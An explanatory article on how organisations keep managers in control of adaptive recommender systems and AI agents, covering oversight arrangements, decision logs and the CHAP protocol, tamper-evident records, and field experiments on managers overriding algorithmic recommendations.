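# Human oversight of adaptive recommender systems in managerial decisions

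## How an adaptive recommender enters a manager's decision

Human oversight of adaptive recommender systems is the set of practices an organisation uses to keep its managers in control of software that advises them and changes as it learns. An adaptive recommender system proposes a decision, such as how much stock to order, what price to set or which applicant to interview. It then updates its later proposals using data on how managers responded and what happened afterwards. Better-known recommender systems suggest films and products to consumers, and a bad suggestion mostly affects the consumer who follows it. A manager, however, acts for an employer, often makes decisions that affect other people's jobs, pay or supplies, and has to answer for the result.

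Oversight practices include recording recommendations and responses, limiting what the software may do alone, passing some cases to a person and auditing past decisions. All of them concern what happens when a manager receives a recommendation and either follows it or does something else.

### From decision support to agents

Decision support became a research field in the 1970s. Its early tools forecast demand or searched for the cheapest plan, and left the rest to the manager. *Models and Managers*, John Little's 1970 paper, set out what a manager needs from such a model. It should be easy to understand and communicate with, seldom give absurd answers, and cover as many of the important factors as it can. Little also wanted it to be "easy to control", meaning that the user knows which inputs would produce a desired answer, and "adaptive", meaning that the model can change as new information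 comes in. These two requirements are in tension when software updates itself from data, because a manager who has worked out how the inputs lead to the answer may find months later that the same inputs lead to a different one.

Much business software can either recommend an action or carry it out. According to Oracle's *Replenishment*, a chapter in the manual for its retail software, a retailer can set the program to recommend orders, which staff then add to a purchase order by hand, or to create the purchase orders directly, depending on how much automation the retailer wants.

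Newer systems use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A language model connected to tools such as an ordering system becomes an agent, which can carry out steps as well as describe them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) combines a classical formula with such an agent. The formula takes a target level of stock, subtracts what is already on its way and caps the result. The agent receives this quantity and may replace it. Its instructions list the formula's assumptions (steady demand, on-time delivery, no check for lost orders), because an override makes most sense when one of them fails. The agent returns a quantity with a written rationale, and it can store notes for the next period. In such a design, the agent may override the formula's recommendation before any manager has seen it.

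*Flowr* (2026) describes agents for large supermarket chains that do more than recommend. One agent calculates order quantities from forecasts and stock levels, compares suppliers on quality, reliability and price, and drafts the purchase orders. It sends the drafts to a person for review and approval and, at the same time, to a second agent that transmits them to suppliers.

### Once round the loop

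The running example is an invented retailer whose 40 store managers each receive 250 order recommendations a week, or 10,000 across the company. This scale is realistic, as *Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* draws on a real retailer where 60 managers made over 300,000 such decisions in several months, or about 5,000 each. A manager at the invented retailer would reach 5,000 in 20 weeks. At one minute per recommendation, each manager would spend a little over four hours a week on them.

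Take one product in one store, a yoghurt that sells about 20 pots a day. The loop begins with data: past sales, 20 pots on the shelf and 10 more on a lorry. From these the system computes a recommendation. The order has to last three days, so a simple rule sets a target of three days' forecast sales plus a reserve of 15 pots:

target = 3 × 20 + 15 = 75

The store already has or expects 30 pots, which leaves a recommended order of 45.

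The manager can then respond by accepting the recommendation and ordering 45, modifying it, say to 60, or rejecting it, so that no order goes out. Modifications and rejections both count as overrides. The action is the order the supplier finally receives, which can differ from what the manager entered, for instance because the supplier ships only in cases of twelve. Over the next three days, the result appears as sales, waste or an empty shelf. The system updates its forecast with that result, and the loop starts again.

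Adherence is the share of recommendations that managers carry out as given:

adherence = recommendations carried out as given ÷ recommendations issued

If the 40 managers accept 8,000 recommendations in one week, modify 1,500 and reject 500, adherence is 80 per cent. Individual stores can differ widely from that average. For example, if one manager accepts 245 of 250 recommendations (98 per cent) and another accepts 155 of 250 (62 per cent), their combined adherence is also 80 per cent.

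Separating the steps helps to locate a mistake. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply a different test to each of prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A prediction (20 pots a day) has to be accurate. A recommendation (order 45) needs sound grounds, so a good forecast with a badly chosen reserve still leads to a bad recommendation. For a decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised any judgement, and for an execution, whether the actor had the authority and whether anyone can undo the action.

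### What adaptation adds

A manager who supervises a fixed rule can learn its recurring errors, such as ordering too little before a holiday, and correct for them each year. An adaptive system may stop making that error and start making another, so the manager's sense of when to trust it can become outdated even if no one announces a change.

The manager's own responses also help to change the advice, sometimes in a direction nobody chose. Suppose the system moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest daily sales:

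new forecast = 0.8 × old forecast + 0.2 × latest daily sales

Customers still want 20 pots of yoghurt a day, but the manager cuts the recommended order from 45 pots to 15. The store now has 45 pots instead of 75 to meet a demand of 60, and it sells all of them, an average of 15 a day. The forecast falls to 19 and the next target from 75 to 72. Had the manager accepted the recommendation, sales would have averaged 20 a day and the forecast would not have changed. If the manager holds the stock at 45 pots for four rounds in a row, the forecast drops to about 17 and the target to about 66, although demand is the same. The recommendations have moved towards the manager's cuts, and the manager may well take that as proof that the cuts were right.

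Better software can guard against this error by estimating lost sales from the rate of sale before the shelf emptied, as *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* explains. The forecast then stays near 20. But a manager who remembers selling only 45 pots may find the next recommendation excessive and cut the order again.

A system can also learn from how managers respond to its advice. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* presents an early method, which adjusts automatic order advice based on what store managers did with earlier advice. The manager then has several jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where a person's input trains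 the system. A store manager who changes an order from 45 to 15 does all three with one entry. These jobs can conflict. If the manager cut the order because a refrigerator broke down this week, the change was sensible but is poor training data for next week's forecast.

### Three arrangements of human control

Organisations can have the manager approve each decision, watch and step in, or set goals and review totals. Practitioners often call these roles being in, on and over the loop. The last column of the table follows Darapaneni and colleagues; the other columns apply the roles to the invented retailer.

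| Arrangement | At the retailer | If the manager does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision (in the loop) | Each manager clears 250 recommendations a week | No order goes out | Approval becomes routine clicking when volume is high |
| Watching and stepping in (on the loop) | Orders leave at 6 p.m. unless the manager stops or changes them | The order goes out as recommended | Attention fades, or alerts become too many to heed |
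| Setting goals and reviewing totals (over the loop) | Head office sets a waste target and reviews each store monthly | The system carries on under the existing goals | Gradual change and harm in single cases come to light late |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two oversight roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A gate is a person whose approval the process needs, and a switch is a person who can redirect a process that otherwise continues. An influential scale of automation levels places the two next to each other: at level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard this step as a change in kind. If a store manager who acts as a gate is ill for a day, no orders go out and the shelves run short. If the manager is a switch, every order goes out unreviewed.

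The same test settles some unclear cases. A compulsory signature is a gate, however routine it has become. A manager who reviews a week's orders together before any are sent can still change each one, so the delay makes no difference. If the manager reads the list only after the orders have gone, the review can influence only later orders. Baum and Laux count this delayed review as a form of being on the loop. They also include setting limits in advance, which other sections treat as autonomy limits (rules on what the system may do without approval). Darapaneni and colleagues put setting objectives and reviewing totals in a separate category. Under either classification, the person no longer deals with individual orders.

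Terms for human oversight can mislead, so it is safer to ask how the process runs. Baum and Laux point out that in computer science, "human in the loop" covers both a person whom a learning system repeatedly asks to label examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In the design that *Flowr* describes, the person is a gate only if transmission to the supplier waits for their approval. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, an Austrian government page on the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, lists human-in-command alongside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains human-in-command as people keeping ultimate authority even where the system acts by itself. The term describes who holds power over the system, and it is compatible with any of the three arrangements.

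An organisation can also combine these forms of oversight. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layering them by what is at stake, so the retailer might require approval for orders above a certain value, let routine orders go out unless a manager vetoes them, and review the totals every month. The combination may also change over time. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat approval by a person as today's default, and many expect a shift towards people monitoring the system and intervening when needed. One of them, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start, with their control gradually relaxed as confidence grows. Such a shift changes the meaning of adherence, because when orders go out unless vetoed, an order that nobody looked at counts as adherence just like one that a manager checked and approved.

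### Why managers may override, and what can go wrong

One reason to let managers override the system is that they may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. A store manager may know that a street festival will double Saturday's trade, or that roadworks will keep customers away. Someone deciding on a promotion may know that an employee's figures fell because she was covering for a sick colleague. Managers can also know about a cost that the system's formula leaves out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, the store managers took account of the cost of handling goods in the store, which the ordering system ignored. A manager may move a delivery from a busy Friday to a quiet Wednesday to reduce that cost, even if she agrees with the system's forecast.

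The other reason for leaving the decision with a person is responsibility. A training slide, reportedly from IBM in 1979, says that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision". *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what people know of the slide's origin: an image was shared online in 2017, the original was lost in a flood, and an IBM archivist searched without success. The slide's argument supports leaving the decision with a person, but it does not show that clicking to approve a recommendation is enough to make that person answerable.

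Darapaneni and colleagues support this objection with the case of a lending company whose agent proposes, among other things, to freeze borrowers' accounts. One reviewer checks about 300 proposals a day. They argue that the company remains accountable for the frozen accounts, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is placed to take the blame for a failure without having the authority or information to prevent it. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the agent's reviewer. The retailer's managers have a much lighter load of 250 recommendations a week, but they also have to run a store.

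Managers who are free to override recommendations may do so needlessly. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* uses a distinction by Sun and colleagues (2022) between information deviations, which rest on something the manager knows, and complexity deviations, which arise because the manager does not understand the recommendation. The cut from 45 pots to 15 could be either, and the order would look the same. The refrigerator may have broken down, or the manager may have seen that the store sold only 45 pots last time and taken this for the whole demand, forgetting that the shelf was empty by the third day.

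The opposite danger is unthinking acceptance, which researchers link to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. If a faulty data feed turns an order for 45 pots into 450, a manager halfway down a list of 250 lines may approve it with the rest. Baum and Laux note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they formed their judgement apart from the system or through it. A manager who counts the stock before opening the program can compare that count with the recommendation, while one who starts from the recommendation can judge only whether it looks plausible.

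If head office makes overrides laborious to discourage careless ones, it also discourages the manager who knows about the festival, and approving everything becomes the easiest way through the list. The retailer cannot tell from adherence figures alone whether a store has a problem with careless overrides or unthinking approval. A manager who accepts 98 per cent of recommendations may check every line and find the software right, or may have stopped looking. One who accepts 62 per cent may be very well informed or merely stubborn. To tell these cases apart, the retailer needs to know what each manager did, why, and what followed.

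## Recording each recommendation and the manager's response

A decision log is a lasting record of each recommendation, the manager's response, the action that followed and the result. Ordinary business records leave most of this out. In a purchasing system, an order for 30 bottles of juice looks the same whether the software recommended 30 or recommended 48 and the manager reduced it. A year later, people are unlikely to remember which happened.

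### The fields of a decision log

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, set out a compact record for software that advises clinicians:

record = (s, r, δ, a, k, c, o)

Here s is the patient's state when the system made its recommendation, r is the recommendation, δ is the response (accept, modify or reject), and a is the action taken. k is the clinician, c is the context (in this case, the contract that determines how the clinic earns its money), and o is a later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. The same structure applies outside medicine. For a shop, s is the stock and the forecast, k is the store manager, and c is the rules and incentives that affect the order, such as a bonus for low waste.

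An adaptive system needs a few more fields, because the software that made a recommendation may have changed by the time someone asks about it. The table gives a complete record from the invented retailer, for a juice that store 17 orders once a week. The ordering rule is the same as for the yoghurt, here with seven days' sales and a reserve of 10 bottles:

7 × 8 + 10 − (12 + 6) = 48

| Field | Entry | What it makes possible later |
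|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Forecast 8 a day, reserve 10, 12 in the store, 6 on the way | Reconstructing how the system arrived at 48 |
| Model version | 3.2, updated 6 September | Separating one version's errors from the next one's |
| Recommendation | 48 bottles | Measuring adherence and the size of overrides |
| Confidence | 90 per cent range for the week's demand: 44 to 68 | Checking whether nine weeks in ten really fall inside the range |
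| Alternatives | 42 or 54 bottles | Seeing whether the system considered anything close to the manager's choice |
| Probability of this choice | 0.8 (0.1 for each alternative) | Estimating how a different ordering policy would have done |
| Viewer and viewing time | Manager of store 17, 21 seconds | Finding approvals too quick for anyone to have read the line |
| Response | Modified | Distinguishing a change from a rejection or no answer |
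| Action taken | 30 ordered, 30 delivered | Matching the result to what actually happened |
| Reason | "Road closed" | Telling a temporary local event from a forecasting error |
| Result, added 15 September | 41 sold, 7 left, shelf never empty | Judging both the recommendation and the override |

The record must include a copy of the inputs as they were when the system made the recommendation. If a clerk corrects the stock count from 12 to 2 the next morning, anyone who repeats the calculation with the corrected figure will get 58, and the system's recommendation of 48 will look like a mistake. The version number must also refer to a saved copy of the model, because the number is of little use if the software has overwritten that version's settings.

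The probability field matters when a system deliberately varies its recommendations to learn. If it recommends 54 bottles in one out of ten comparable cases, an analyst can estimate how a policy of always recommending 54 would have performed by counting each of those cases ten times. The system has to save the probability when it makes the recommendation, since a later version would assign a different one. If it always gives the same recommendation for the same inputs, the probability is 1, and the log contains no direct evidence about the alternatives except where managers overrode the advice.

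A long viewing time does not prove that a manager paid attention to a recommendation, because the manager may have left it on the screen while serving a customer. Half a second, however, is too short for a careful check.

A week later, the retailer can assess the override. The store had 48 bottles in all and sold 41. Since the shelf never emptied, 41 was the whole demand, and an order of 48 would have left 25 bottles over instead of 7. Had the store sold out, sales would have understated demand, so the record has to include whether the shelf emptied. Recording the manager's reason also helps, because a retailer who knows the road was closed can leave that week out of the forecast update. Otherwise, under the updating rule from the yoghurt example, a week of 41 sales would lower the forecast from 8 bottles a day to about 7.6, and the next target by three bottles.

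### Why accepting or rejecting is too little to record

Many of these fields are necessary because a flag that shows only "accepted" or "overridden" is the same whether the manager cuts an order of 48 bottles to 30, raises it to 300 or cancels it.

Acceptances can mislead as well. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who are each advised to start a patient on a drug for heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started anyone on the drug, so he refers the patient to a specialist. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts, as she does 95 per cent of all recommendations. If the system recorded only whether each clinician accepted, it would count two responses in favour of the drug and one against. Singh and colleagues argue that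 only the experienced doctor's response is reliable evidence about the recommendation. Ordering juice takes less specialised skill than prescribing, so inexperience probably explains fewer overrides in shops, but a store manager who accepts almost everything poses the same problem.

The log also has to link the manager's alternative to the recommendation it replaced. Suppose the manager rejects the recommended order for 48 and then enters an order for 30 on another screen. Unless the two records share an identifier, the retailer can't tell that this manager preferred 30 to 48 under these conditions. This comparison is more informative than a rejection alone because it includes the direction and size of the disagreement.

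Missing answers need their own codes. A manager may open a recommendation and leave it unanswered (silence), or the deadline may pass before anyone opens it (a timeout). She may also abstain by declaring that she should not be the one to decide, for example because the order exceeds her authority. Or a technical failure may keep the recommendation from appearing on her screen.

These codes can change the figures considerably where orders go out unless the manager stops them. Suppose a manager approves 150 of the week's 250 recommendations, changes 30, abstains on 5 and leaves 65 unanswered, 50 of them unopened. The 65 go out as recommended, so adherence is 215 out of 250, or 86 per cent, although the manager approved only 60 per cent. Each kind of missing answer needs a different remedy. Many timeouts may mean that the manager has too much to do, while repeated abstentions on large orders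 suggest that the recommendations are going to the wrong person.

### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

According to *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), most companies that record such responses do so separately in each application, so changes made in a ticketing tool and in a document editor are recorded differently. The June 2026 paper, written by three employees of the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a common format. CHAP is a protocol, a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange, and it covers work that people share with AI agents.

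The work takes place in a workspace with a list of participants, a set of tasks and a log. A central service, the Coordinator, receives each message and checks, among other things, that the sender belongs to the workspace, has the authority for this step and is not repeating an old message. If it accepts the message, it updates the task and logs the message in a single operation, so neither can happen without the other.

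In CHAP, a reviewer can approve, reject or override an agent's draft, abstain, or escalate the draft to someone else. "Override" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because it refers to approving a changed version, and a rejection is a separate event.

An override event identifies the original by a fingerprint of its content. It also holds the final version, the difference between the two, the reviewer, a written rationale, tags, references to relevant policies and the time. CHAP records the difference in JSON Patch, an existing internet standard that breaks a change into operations, each with a location. The change to the juice order would be a single operation that replaces the value at "quantity" with 30. In the paper's main example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The reviewer replaces one paragraph with a more sympathetic one, adds another about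 a goodwill credit, and explains that the tone was "too procedural for an eight-year customer". Because the changes and tags have a fixed format, an analyst can count them across thousands of cases without comparing documents by hand.

The event can also carry a flag called intent_preserved, which is true if the reviewer expressed the same decision differently and false if the reviewer made a different decision. A claims handler who adds a missing detail to an explanation without changing the insurance decision would set it to true. A law partner who doubles a liability cap from 12 to 24 months' fees would set it to false. Shahid and colleagues reason that many overrides marked true point to a delivery problem, such as a poor template, and many marked false point to a problem with the agent's judgement.

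The line between them is harder to draw than these cases suggest. In the damaged-order example, the flag is true even though the reviewer also requested a credit that the agent had not offered, which a finance department might well call a new decision. CHAP leaves the flag's exact meaning to its users. The flag would add little for order quantities, since almost every change of number is a different decision. It would be more useful for recommendations written in prose, such as a draft employee appraisal, where a manager may soften a sentence or reverse the verdict.

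Another field, logical_id, identifies the item that a series of versions describes. The 48-bottle recommendation and the 30-bottle order would share a logical_id, which links the advice to the alternative. CHAP also treats abstention as a separate event, with categories such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or the limit of someone's authority.

Shahid and colleagues list eight questions that an organisation should be able to answer from its log, including who delegated a task, which version of the agent did it, and what a reviewer changed and why, but none covers how the decision turned out. A retailer that adopted CHAP would have to decide how to record sales, probabilities and viewing times. The protocol can carry such data as part of a task's content but does not interpret them.

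CHAP is also largely untested. Shahid and his co-authors consider version 0.2, a public draft, ready for experiments and early pilots but not yet a stable standard. Two implementations, in different programming languages, pass the same conformance tests, but Brightbeam AI published both the implementations and the tests. The paper's twelve cases, from a lone programmer to a drug factory, illustrate how the protocol might help but report no trials. No independent test appears to have been published. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026) is an announcement, and Shahid wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*. The next steps he and his co-authors list include an implementation by an independent team and comparative studies across sectors.

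### What tamper evidence can prove

A log that people can edit is poor evidence in a dispute. If the juice had sold out by Wednesday, the manager might be tempted to change the reason, or someone at head office might be tempted to change the recommendation. CHAP's log is append-only, so participants can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones. They add corrections as new entries, along with results that arrive a week later. The order of entries shows that the manager gave "road closed" as the reason before anyone knew the sales.

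To make alterations visible, a log can use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some content, and in a chain each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from zero, the juice record gives:

- recommendation of 48: 7 × 0 + 48 = 48, remainder 48
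- order of 30: 7 × 48 + 30 = 366, remainder 75
- sales of 41: 7 × 75 + 41 = 566, remainder 81

If someone later changes the recommendation to 36 to make the override look smaller, the three fingerprints become 36, 88 and 75, and the last no longer matches the stored 81. Real hash functions produce far longer fingerprints, and nobody can in practice create different content with the same fingerprint. A hash can also tie an approval to the exact version the reviewer received. Shahid and colleagues give the example of an advertising agency whose client later denies having approved a slogan.

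A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. To guard against this, CHAP has two optional safeguards outside that person's control. Participants can sign their own messages, and an outside service can hold proof of the log's state. The simplest installation has neither, only an ordered log and a Coordinator that everyone has to trust. A retailer could get some of this protection by sending the latest fingerprint to its auditor every week.

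None of this guarantees that an entry is true. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP does not protect against a person approving something without reading it. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes a separate draft protocol, which pauses an agent's action, shows a person exactly what the agent intends to do and requires proof that a human being is present and approves. Such proof can rule out approval by another program, but not approval by a person who hasn't thought about the decision.

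### Standards for AI logs

Public standards for AI logs are close to completion but will probably not settle which fields a manager's decision log should have. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. Voting on an earlier version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the text had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. The German standards body DIN now gives the number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. This suggests that the international edition is out or imminent, but the page still marks the European version as a final draft. Organisations should check the standard's status before claiming to follow it.

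CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion European standard on logging, is at an earlier stage. The draft went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning that it may change without notice. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and applies to all sectors.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German technology association, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. Under the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators all trigger logging. A manager's override would presumably count as an intervention, but the information to log is mainly error codes, severity levels, recovery steps, time stamps, and user identities where privacy permits. The draft prescribes no fixed format, although an annex offers a sample data structure. VDE's summary mentions neither the reason for an intervention nor the option the manager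 chose instead, so a retailer could probably follow the standard and still be unable to explain why store 17 ordered 30 bottles.

### The cost of keeping the log

At two kilobytes a record, the retailer's 10,000 weekly recommendations need only about one gigabyte of storage a year. The larger burden is the time managers spend recording their reasons for overrides. With adherence at 80 per cent, each manager overrides 50 recommendations a week. If choosing a reason from a list takes five seconds, that adds about four minutes a week. If writing a sentence takes 30 seconds, it adds 25 minutes, which is a tenth of the time each manager already spends on reviewing and comes to nearly 17 hours a week across the 40 stores.

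Requiring a reason only for overrides makes it quicker to accept a recommendation than to override it. The effect of this on managers' behaviour may matter more than the time spent recording reasons. The retailer could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason for one in 20 acceptances, which would add ten entries per manager each week. Shahid and colleagues warn that a badly designed log could overburden reviewers or encourage them to approve mechanically.

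Hurried managers also pick reasons carelessly. If "local event" is at the top of the list and "other" is at the end, many will choose one of those two. The retailer can test for this by reversing the list in half the stores for a month. If "local event" becomes rare in those stores, managers had been choosing it mostly because it came first. The retailer can check some reasons directly. For example, a road closure should appear in the council's notices and affect other shops on the same street.

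Even a careful manager may not give the real reason for an override. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override, from private information to a lack of skill, and propose inferring the type from patterns across many records rather than expecting clinicians to label their own. A store manager is similarly unlikely to tick "I did not understand the recommendation" if a superior will read it. It is safer to treat reason codes as explanations managers are willing to give, and to compare them with what happened afterwards.

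A log that helps improve the software can also be used to rate the managers who use it, so they have reason to feel watched. Singh and colleagues define a capability score between 0 and 1 for each clinician in each field of work, and mention supervisors as an audience for a more detailed version. In the law-firm case from the CHAP paper, the partner who changes the liability cap adds a tag that blames a junior colleague for not escalating the contract. Shahid and colleagues consider the count of such tags the firm's most useful signal for training. The junior might disagree, and might start to escalate everything. At the retailer, a manager who expects questions about overrides but none about acceptances has a good reason to accept recommendations. Head office can reduce that pressure by announcing in advance what it will use the log for, keeping single entries out of appraisals and letting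 managers see their own records.

Logs also contain personal data about the manager who responds and about other people. If a manager overrides a promotion recommendation and writes that the employee's figures fell because she was covering for a sick colleague, the log now holds health information about someone who had no part in the decision. That colleague may have a legal right to have the information erased, which an append-only log does not allow. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP has not fully solved this problem. They advise keeping sensitive text in a separate encrypted store and putting only a reference and a hash in the log, so that the organisation can delete the text without breaking the chain. But hashing a short entry does little to hide it. If there are only 20 possible reason codes, anyone can compute all 20 hashes and see which one matches, unless the system mixes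 in a random value before hashing and stores that value elsewhere.

How long to keep the records depends on their use. A juice order matters little after a few seasons, but the effects of a promotion may take years to appear. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 reserves long-term storage for logs that regulation or other law requires, and lets each organisation's governance rules determine who may read, write or delete them. The retailer might therefore delete names and free text once it has checked the results, and keep the quantities, model versions and outcomes for longer, subject to any statutory retention period.

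## What managers' overrides do to results, and how many to allow

When the manager of store 17 cut the juice order from 48 bottles to 30, the store avoided 18 surplus bottles, but one success does not show that a retailer gains from letting managers override. Experiments that randomly choose who may override and then compare the groups' results give better evidence than comparing all overridden orders with all accepted ones. Managers tend to override in unusual weeks, when any order is more likely to turn out wrong.

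### Free, limited and no overrides at a vending-machine company

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran an experiment with 553 workers at a large Chinese vending-machine retailer. The company has more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, and uses software to plan restocking. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides (reductions) per machine.

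Workers with unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95 per cent, but sales fell by 1.19 per cent. Workers with limited overrides reduced inventory by 1.28 per cent, about two thirds as much, without harming sales.

Reducing stock is worthwhile only if it saves more than the margin lost on missed sales. Suppose a hypothetical operator has monthly sales of 1,000,000 euros, a 30 per cent margin, and 400,000 euros of stock that costs 2 per cent of its value a month to hold. With unlimited overrides, it would lose 3,570 euros of margin a month and save 156 euros in holding costs. Less spoilage would add to the saving, but the total saving would have to be about 23 times as large to break even. With the limit, the operator would save 102 euros a month and lose no margin. On these assumptions, the limit is far better than unlimited overrides but only slightly better than allowing none.

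Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to selection, because a worker who can change only two products on a machine has to choose the two that matter most. The limit might also have helped by reducing the number of bad overrides, so they estimated local average treatment effects, which measure the effect of overrides on the products that workers changed because their rule allowed it. In its simplest form, the estimate divides the difference in results between two groups by the difference in how often they override. If workers without a limit had cut 10 per cent of orders (an invented figure), an overall sales loss of 1.19 per cent would mean a loss of about 11.9 per cent on each product they cut. If the limited group had made half as many cuts of the same quality, its sales would have fallen by about 0.6 per cent. The estimates supported the selection explanation, as workers under the limit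 chose better products to override.

The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives and products whose sales were still growing. In a simulation, a policy tailored to such differences raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent, but this has not yet been tested on real machines. The paper is a July 2026 preprint about one company that sells cheap goods in small quantities. The same limit might work differently for a manager who orders machinery or sets salaries.

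### New products and old ones

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), an earlier experiment with an earlier kind of tool, also found that a product's age matters. It studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability, but the merchants did better than the tool for products in their growth stage and worse for mature and declining products.

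A likely reason is that a tool forecasting from past sales has little data when a part has only begun to sell, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its exhaust fails. After ten years of steady sales, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant could add.

The retailer in the running example could therefore allow more overrides on a new dessert than on plain yoghurt. With an adaptive system, this permission should expire, because the manager may lose her early advantage once the system has learned from a few months of dessert sales. She will probably still feel that she knows the product best.

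### Why Zara's managers changed the prices

Managers may keep overriding a system even when their own pay depends on the outcome it is designed to improve. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied this at the fashion retailer Zara, which adopted software to recommend clearance prices in 2008. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. One manager per country still set the final prices, and Zara expected these managers to follow the recommendations because their incentive pay was proportional to revenue.

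Zara's managers often overrode the software's markdown recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had data on seven clearance campaigns from winter 2010 to winter 2013. In the first, adherence was 61.0 per cent in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent in franchise countries. Most overrides lowered the price. The median markdown that the software recommended was zero, while the median that managers chose was 19.9 per cent. The paper also cites a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80 per cent of an inventory tool's recommendations after a year.

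Zara's managers had kept their old rule of thumb. Before the software arrived, they divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sale to see when it would run out. If that date fell after the end of the clearance sale, they cut the price. They also merged price categories to have fewer prices to set. The rule was meant to clear the stock, whereas the software was designed to maximise revenue, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a shop has 100 jumpers. At 20 euros it would sell 70 and take 1,400 euros, and at 12 euros it would sell all 100 and take 1,200. The higher price earns more but leaves 30 unsold jumpers on display.

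The data from winter 2010 fit this account. In own-store countries, an override was 0.9 percentage points more likely for each additional week that the stock would last, and 2.6 points more likely for each additional price category within a product group. Franchise managers also overrode more when stock would last longer, but they were 1.5 points less likely to override for each additional price category. They may have been content to hand over the extra work. These are associations, so other differences between the products could explain part of them.

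Zara then changed the dashboard twice. From summer 2011 it showed managers the measure that the software was maximising:

Y = 100 × clearance revenue ÷ value of the initial stock at regular prices

Stock worth 10,000 euros at regular prices that brings in 4,500 euros has a Y of 45. Showing managers this number had no significant effect on adherence. From summer 2012 the dashboard also showed each manager's Y for the same product group and week of the previous year, which gave them a comparison for judging the current score. After this change, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store countries.

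Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption may be wrong, because managers in own-store countries had begun to consider Y before it appeared on the screen, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*. The effect also varied among franchise managers. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that variation is probably chance, since people with extreme figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. Revenue as measured by Y improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013, but other things besides the dashboard could have changed in those three years.

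### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

Managers who reject a recommendation often say they are weighing goals the software ignores. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues checked whether this was true of restaurant inspectors in an American city. The inspectors are public employees, but like many managers they must decide where to spend limited time.

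The inspection department drew up three sets of restaurants likely to violate health rules. Inspectors chose the first set by their own judgement. The second came from a simple formula based on the average number of past violations, and the third from a machine-learning model that used past violations and data from the review site Yelp. Over four two-week periods, inspectors received these restaurants in random order. The department did not tell them that some of the recommendations came from algorithms.

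Restaurants chosen by the two algorithms had over 50 per cent more violations than those the inspectors chose, and the simple formula did almost as well as the complex model. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit an algorithm's choices as the restaurants they ranked highly themselves. Glaeser and colleagues looked for other benefits from these overrides, such as less travel, fewer overdue inspections, or more attention to serious violations and popular restaurants, and found little evidence of any. The inspectors seem to have rejected restaurants that did not fit their own rules of thumb about where violations occur.

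The paper is a preliminary draft, and violations are found only where inspectors go. The paper tests whether this selection could explain the algorithms' advantage and concludes that it could not explain all of it. It also reports interviews with 29 inspection departments, which covered 37 cities. All the departments left inspectors considerable authority over priorities.

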